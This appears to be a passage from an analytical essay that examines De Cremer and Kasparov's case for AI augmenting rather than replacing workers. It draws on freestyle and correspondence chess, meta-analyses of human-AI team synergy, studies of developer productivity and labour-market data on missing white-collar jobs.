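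All this weakens the link De Cremer and Kasparov make between authentic intelligence, such as intuition and judgment, and good teams. The 2005 winners had less chess intuition than their opponents, and they seem to have contributed good management of their engines. That could also be called judgment, and De Cremer and Kasparov do say that people should use judgment to decide how to deploy AI. But if so, experience in the job itself matters less than they imply. Coordination also isn't obviously a human speciality, since the best realistic manager in these simulations was a program.

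### As the engines improved

The case for human coordination also depends on how often the engine needs correcting. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once an engine is far stronger than its human partner, the partner has few chances to improve its moves but as many as ever to spoil them. They call such a partner an "asymmetric error channel".

Suppose a player catches half of the engine's mistakes but also overrules two of its good moves in every game. If the engine makes six mistakes a game, the player corrects three and adds two, a net gain of one. With a better engine that makes only two, the player corrects one and adds two, so the team plays worse than the engine alone, even though the player is no worse at chess or at using engines.

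Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people's useful contribution to shift from choosing moves to choosing and configuring engines, setting goals and handling exceptions. The findings of Krakowski and colleagues are consistent with this, but do not show how long such contributions will remain valuable. Little research addresses the question directly. Of the 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed, only seven evaluated synergy between people and AI.

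Tournament results after 2008 suggest that the centaurs' lead disappeared. Centaurs still did well in 2014, when a team led by Anson Williams of England won a two-month event for 30 freestyle players, as reported in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In 2017 Kasparov remained confident that a centaur with a suitable operator could outperform the best engines. That year an engine, Zor, won the freestyle Ultimate Challenge, and the highest-placed centaur came third. One tournament cannot settle the question, but Zor's win contrasts sharply with 2005, when both Hydra machines failed to reach the last eight.

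Correspondence chess is the main place where people still compete with engines' help. Players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what people could once add to the engines' analysis. Jon Edwards, who wrote it, won the federation's 32nd world championship. In one game he found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to find. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that he thought of himself and then checked with a computer. These are convincing examples of a person and an engine finding something that the engine had missed.

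Edwards writes that engines using neural networks changed everything. He won the world title with only two victories, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. In another game of the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and still only drew. He now thinks such slow manoeuvring may be people's main remaining hope.

Ten players shared the title in the next final. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that 126 of the final's 136 games were draws and that the other ten were wins only because one player, a former world champion, had died. Tani also reports difficulty finding enough qualified players who want to take part in the following finals. According to Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. In November 2025 Nickel started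 a tournament to test a scoring system that gives more points to a player who finishes a drawn game with extra material.

So many draws leave centaurs little room to outscore engines, but they do not prove that the human players contribute nothing. Perfect play in chess very probably leads to a draw. If an engine alone can nearly always draw against the best opposition, a centaur can hardly score better, however clever the person is. Most companies are far from such a limit. A better marketing plan or a cheaper factory can still increase profits, so a person who could not improve an engine's chess results might still add something at work.

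De Cremer and Kasparov could also reply that chess is a closed system, so the decline of the centaur is no surprise, and that people might remain valuable for much longer in open systems. This is a fair defence of their advice to companies, but if chess is too unlike business for the failure of centaurs to count against that advice, the success of centaurs in 2005 cannot support it either.

### Learning from the machine

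People can also use an engine to improve their own play without consulting it during games. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025) with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from the program's internal calculations that seemed to correspond to chess ideas. They kept those that were absent from human games and seemed teachable, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters, who did better after studying them.

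This is augmentation through learning, so the measure is how much a person's performance improves after the lessons, not how strong AlphaZero is. Four players is a very small sample, but ordinary chess engines seem to have had a similar effect on a much larger scale. In his 2010 essay, Kasparov observed that children no longer needed a professional trainer to practise against top-level opposition. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and younger players then broke it twenty times in less than two decades. Kasparov also credits databases of past games, which let young players absorb patterns much faster than before.

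Unlike the centaurs' advantage, this benefit need not shrink as engines improve, because players may learn more from a stronger engine. It is most valuable to people who must later decide without help, as grandmasters do in ordinary tournaments. A company that can consult the AI on every decision has less reason to pay for its employees to learn from it, unless it wants them to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

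## Augmentation, synergy and replacement at work

De Cremer and Kasparov wrote for managers, who mostly oversee work that is less structured than chess. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments in which people use AI for such work, and the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues pool the results. The 2024 review covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classifies or predicts. The other review, *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

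The experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or text quality. To compare them, both reviews use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Augmentation (g, with 95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
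| Synergy (g, with 95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation effect of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. This benefit is substantial, but average synergy was negative in both reviews. The reviews share hardly any studies, so the newer one is close to an independent test of the earlier result.

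The synergy figure is the less reliable of the two. In *AutoAnalysis* it comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the eight most unusual ones shrinks the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance determines which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the team is then compared with that higher score. The bias is small when one partner is much better than the other.

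### When teams gained and when they lost

In the 2024 review, the best predictor of synergy was which partner did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, with a synergy effect of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. This weakens the essay's argument in the long run, because AI will overtake people at more tasks as it improves, and teams will then do worse than the AI alone on those tasks unless companies find better ways of combining the two.

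The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, teams seemed to do better (0.19), although with only 34 results Vaccaro and colleagues could not rule out a true effect of zero. They suggest that creative work usually includes a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

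Much of the loss occurs when people make the final decision. The claims handler in the earlier example, who scored 72 with an AI that scored 80 alone, might have corrected 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes and changed 14 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. In the two real tasks, people spoiled about four more answers in every hundred than they corrected when working on the fake hotel reviews, but corrected seventeen more than they spoiled when working on the birds.

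De Cremer and Kasparov advise leaders to prepare for employees who distrust AI. This is good advice in the case of the hotel reviews, where people would have done better to overrule the AI less often, but it would have done harm in the case of the birds. To tell which case applies, a leader has to know how well the AI does alone and whether people's corrections are usually right. She can't learn this by watching how the team gets on, and few companies will know it unless they measure it.

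Giving people an AI tool doesn't always improve their work. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) cites a study by MIT researchers in which radiologists became less accurate when they used an AI diagnostic tool. The radiologists were doing work they were trained for, so inexperience with the task can't explain the result.

One popular remedy is to have the AI explain its advice. The 2024 review found no effect of explanations on synergy. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its advice, but the explanations could simply have persuaded them to follow it more often. If the AI is better than the person, following its advice more often will raise the person's score, whether or not she understands it.

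### Dividing the work

The evidence supports the essay's advice on coordination better than its advice on distrust. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues included only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Average synergy was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could have been negative. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had more evidence and found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments where people and AI did different sub-tasks.

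They call this finding exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Tasks that are easy to divide may also be easier for teams in other ways. The finding is still the most direct evidence outside chess that process matters. It also suggests that the useful skill is knowing which parts of a job to hand over, which depends more on the job than on team spirit.

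Companies often settle for a vaguer arrangement, in which a person stays "in the loop". Fortune (2026) reported on a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. The researchers observed three very different ways of being "in the loop", which had different effects on performance and on the consultants' skills. Whether adding a person helps depends on the situation and on how the process is designed. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, used simulations to challenge the common assumption that it is always the safe choice.

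People can also help because they have information the AI lacks. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who wrote a sympathetic account of the essay in July 2021, gives an example from baseball. Scouts who watch and meet young players predicted their careers about 15 per cent better than statistics alone did. Good scouts use the statistics too, and add what they have learned in person. This advantage needs no special human faculty, because it comes from having seen the player. It lasts until someone gives the computer the scout's notes or a video of the game, and in many jobs that kind of information is now easy to supply.

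To divide a task well between people and AI, a company must work out which parts the AI can do without help. It then also knows which parts it no longer needs to pay a person to do, which makes dividing the work an awkward way to defend jobs.

### How augmentation can reduce employment

The title of the essay presents augmentation and replacement as alternatives. For a single employee they mostly are. For a company they are not, because the number of people it needs depends on how much each one produces:

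headcount = output demanded ÷ output per worker

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers, who each settle 20 claims a day, or 2,000 in total. With AI, each handler settles 30. The number of handlers the insurer needs then depends on how many claims come in.

| Claims per day | Claims per handler | Handlers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (no change) | 30 | 67 |
| 2,400 (+20%) | 30 | 80 |
| 3,000 (+50%) | 30 | 100 |
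| 3,600 (+80%) | 30 | 120 |

The AI augments the handlers equally in every row, with each settling ten more claims a day than before. There may also be synergy if the handlers catch errors that the AI would make alone. But in the first row a third of the jobs disappear, even though a person still settles every claim.

Wladawsky-Berger gives the usual reply to this worry, that automation has often raised output enough to increase employment in the long run, which is the outcome in the last row. Whether a company ends up there depends on how much more its customers buy. If the labour cost of a claim falls by a third and the insurer passes on the whole saving, it needs 50 per cent more claims to keep everyone busy. But making claims cheaper to settle doesn't cause more car accidents. Software is more hopeful, since many businesses would buy more of it at a lower price.

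### What happened in software

Programmers have adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than almost anyone else. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their productivity within a year, which he would measure by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted.

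The company reached its target after ten months. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46, after comparing developers with others in the same month to remove the effects of anything that affected everyone. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

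Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, then kept rising for months with practice. This fits the essay's view that people must learn to work with the machine, although developers who were getting more done for other reasons would also have used AI more.

Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, faster than the average per developer, which implies that about 50% more developers were submitting code by the end. Some of the additional developers were probably managers, whose output rose more than anyone's after they adopted AI. So at this company, augmentation coincided with more people writing code, as in the last row of the insurer's table.

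The extra code still needed checking, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each of them doubled. The company responded mostly by automating the checks. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

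However, more pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow the gains from the first lines of code to the finished product. With the full range of AI tools, including agents that work unattended, developers saved 180 per cent more changes to their code and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

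Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity this low means that more of one input hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let A be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next step, and Y the output, with equal weights on the two inputs:

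Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1, and doubling the code raises it to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because A⁻³ can't fall below zero and the human term doesn't change.

In this model, people keep their jobs because they are the bottleneck, whether or not they have intuition or any other special gift. This protects them less than it seems to, because companies have a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. The company that He and colleagues studied had moved much of its code review to machines within a year.

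Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. If demand for software doesn't grow, companies will eventually need fewer people to meet it.

The effect of AI on work is also getting harder to measure. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI. According to O'Reilly, METR has since concluded that the tools have become more useful, but it can no longer run a proper comparison because the keenest users refuse to work without them.

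### The missing office jobs

If augmentation were reducing employment across the economy, output in the affected industries would grow while jobs did not. This has happened in the United States in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce more than 40 per cent of the country's output. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), their output kept growing over the three years to early 2026, but employment in them was 1.9 per cent below its November 2022 peak. Private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1 per cent over the same period.

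In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published a report on white-collar work. Its main finding, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The gap arose mostly because companies didn't hire people, not because they dismissed them. To show how this happens, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, imagines in *Three Million Missing Jobs* a manager who decides not to hire this quarter and then decides the same in each of the next two. The insurer could get from 100 handlers to 67 this way without dismissing anyone, and without anyone there deciding to replace people with AI.

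AI may not explain the whole gap, according to the report, since higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports this. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised any work around it. AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it. Levanon, however, finds it hard to dismiss the gap as an after-effect of the pandemic.

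In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people in them actually used AI. In the occupations with the heaviest use, real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, and top earners showed no significant effect. If this is right, companies have so far taken their gains from AI out of pay, and workers can lose from AI even when they keep their jobs, which a count of jobs would not show.

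The clearest sign that AI is involved comes from junior positions. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it hardly changed. This is a problem for the division of labour in De Cremer and Kasparov's essay, which gives routine, lower-level tasks to AI and keeps judgment for people. People usually acquire judgment in a trade by doing its routine tasks first, so a company that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced people to lead its teams of people and AI.

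### Whether companies will choose augmentation

De Cremer and Kasparov advise business leaders, assuming that they can choose whether AI augments or replaces workers. Philipp Gerbert doubts that augmentation will remain the only sensible choice. In *AI and the ‘Augmentation’ Fallacy*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls it shortsighted to expect machines only to assist people. He also uses chess as his example, but he cites AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play. Some companies, he writes, are already building simulated environments in which an AI can teach itself in the same way, without human training or real-world data.

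AlphaZero is a good counterexample to the claim that AI depends on a steady supply of external data, but how far its method extends is less clear. A simulated chess game is exactly like a real one, while the accuracy of a simulated market depends on its builder's assumptions. Gerbert's argument is therefore strongest for work such as running a warehouse, which a company can simulate accurately, and weakest for the long-term strategy that De Cremer and Kasparov reserve for people.

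De Cremer kept to his position in the 2024 interview with Northeastern Global News, saying that the purpose of AI is ultimately to "enhance human intelligence" and summing up his school's message as "humans first and tech second". He wants leaders to use AI in ways that benefit the entire workforce. This advice concerns the people a company already employs, so a leader could follow all of it and still hire fewer new people.

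De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer make a more commercial argument in *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*. They concede that companies that automate and cut staff will probably see gains sooner. But they expect augmentation to do better in the long run, because success depends on how employees feel about their work, whether they use the new tools and whether the best ones stay. Employees who expect AI to cost them their jobs have little reason to show the company how to use it well.

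This seems right for companies that will still need skilled people. It is less convincing where AI can soon do the work alone, because a company need not worry about keeping staff it won't need. De Neve and colleagues also treat augmentation as a growth strategy, in which the company uses its more productive staff to bring in new revenue. The insurer would need another thousand claims a day to do this, and would presumably get them by taking customers from its rivals, whose own handlers would then have less to do.

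Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, thinks incentives are the main obstacle to augmentation. According to *The AI Productivity Lie*, a business blog post, he believes companies automate by default and rarely make a conscious decision about which work people should keep doing. Savings from job cuts appear in the next set of accounts, while the value of better work is harder to see. Even a leader who agrees with De Cremer and Kasparov may therefore find automation easier to justify to shareholders.

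An article in The Atlantic puts more of the responsibility on AI designers. It argues that people should insist on systems built to collaborate with doctors, teachers and building contractors rather than replace them. The argument is based partly on a forecast that AI won't be ready to do such work alone for most of the next decade, and such forecasts have a poor record.

Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, looks beyond individual companies. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. There is unmet need for all three, so, unlike the insurer, they have extra demand to meet if someone pays for it.
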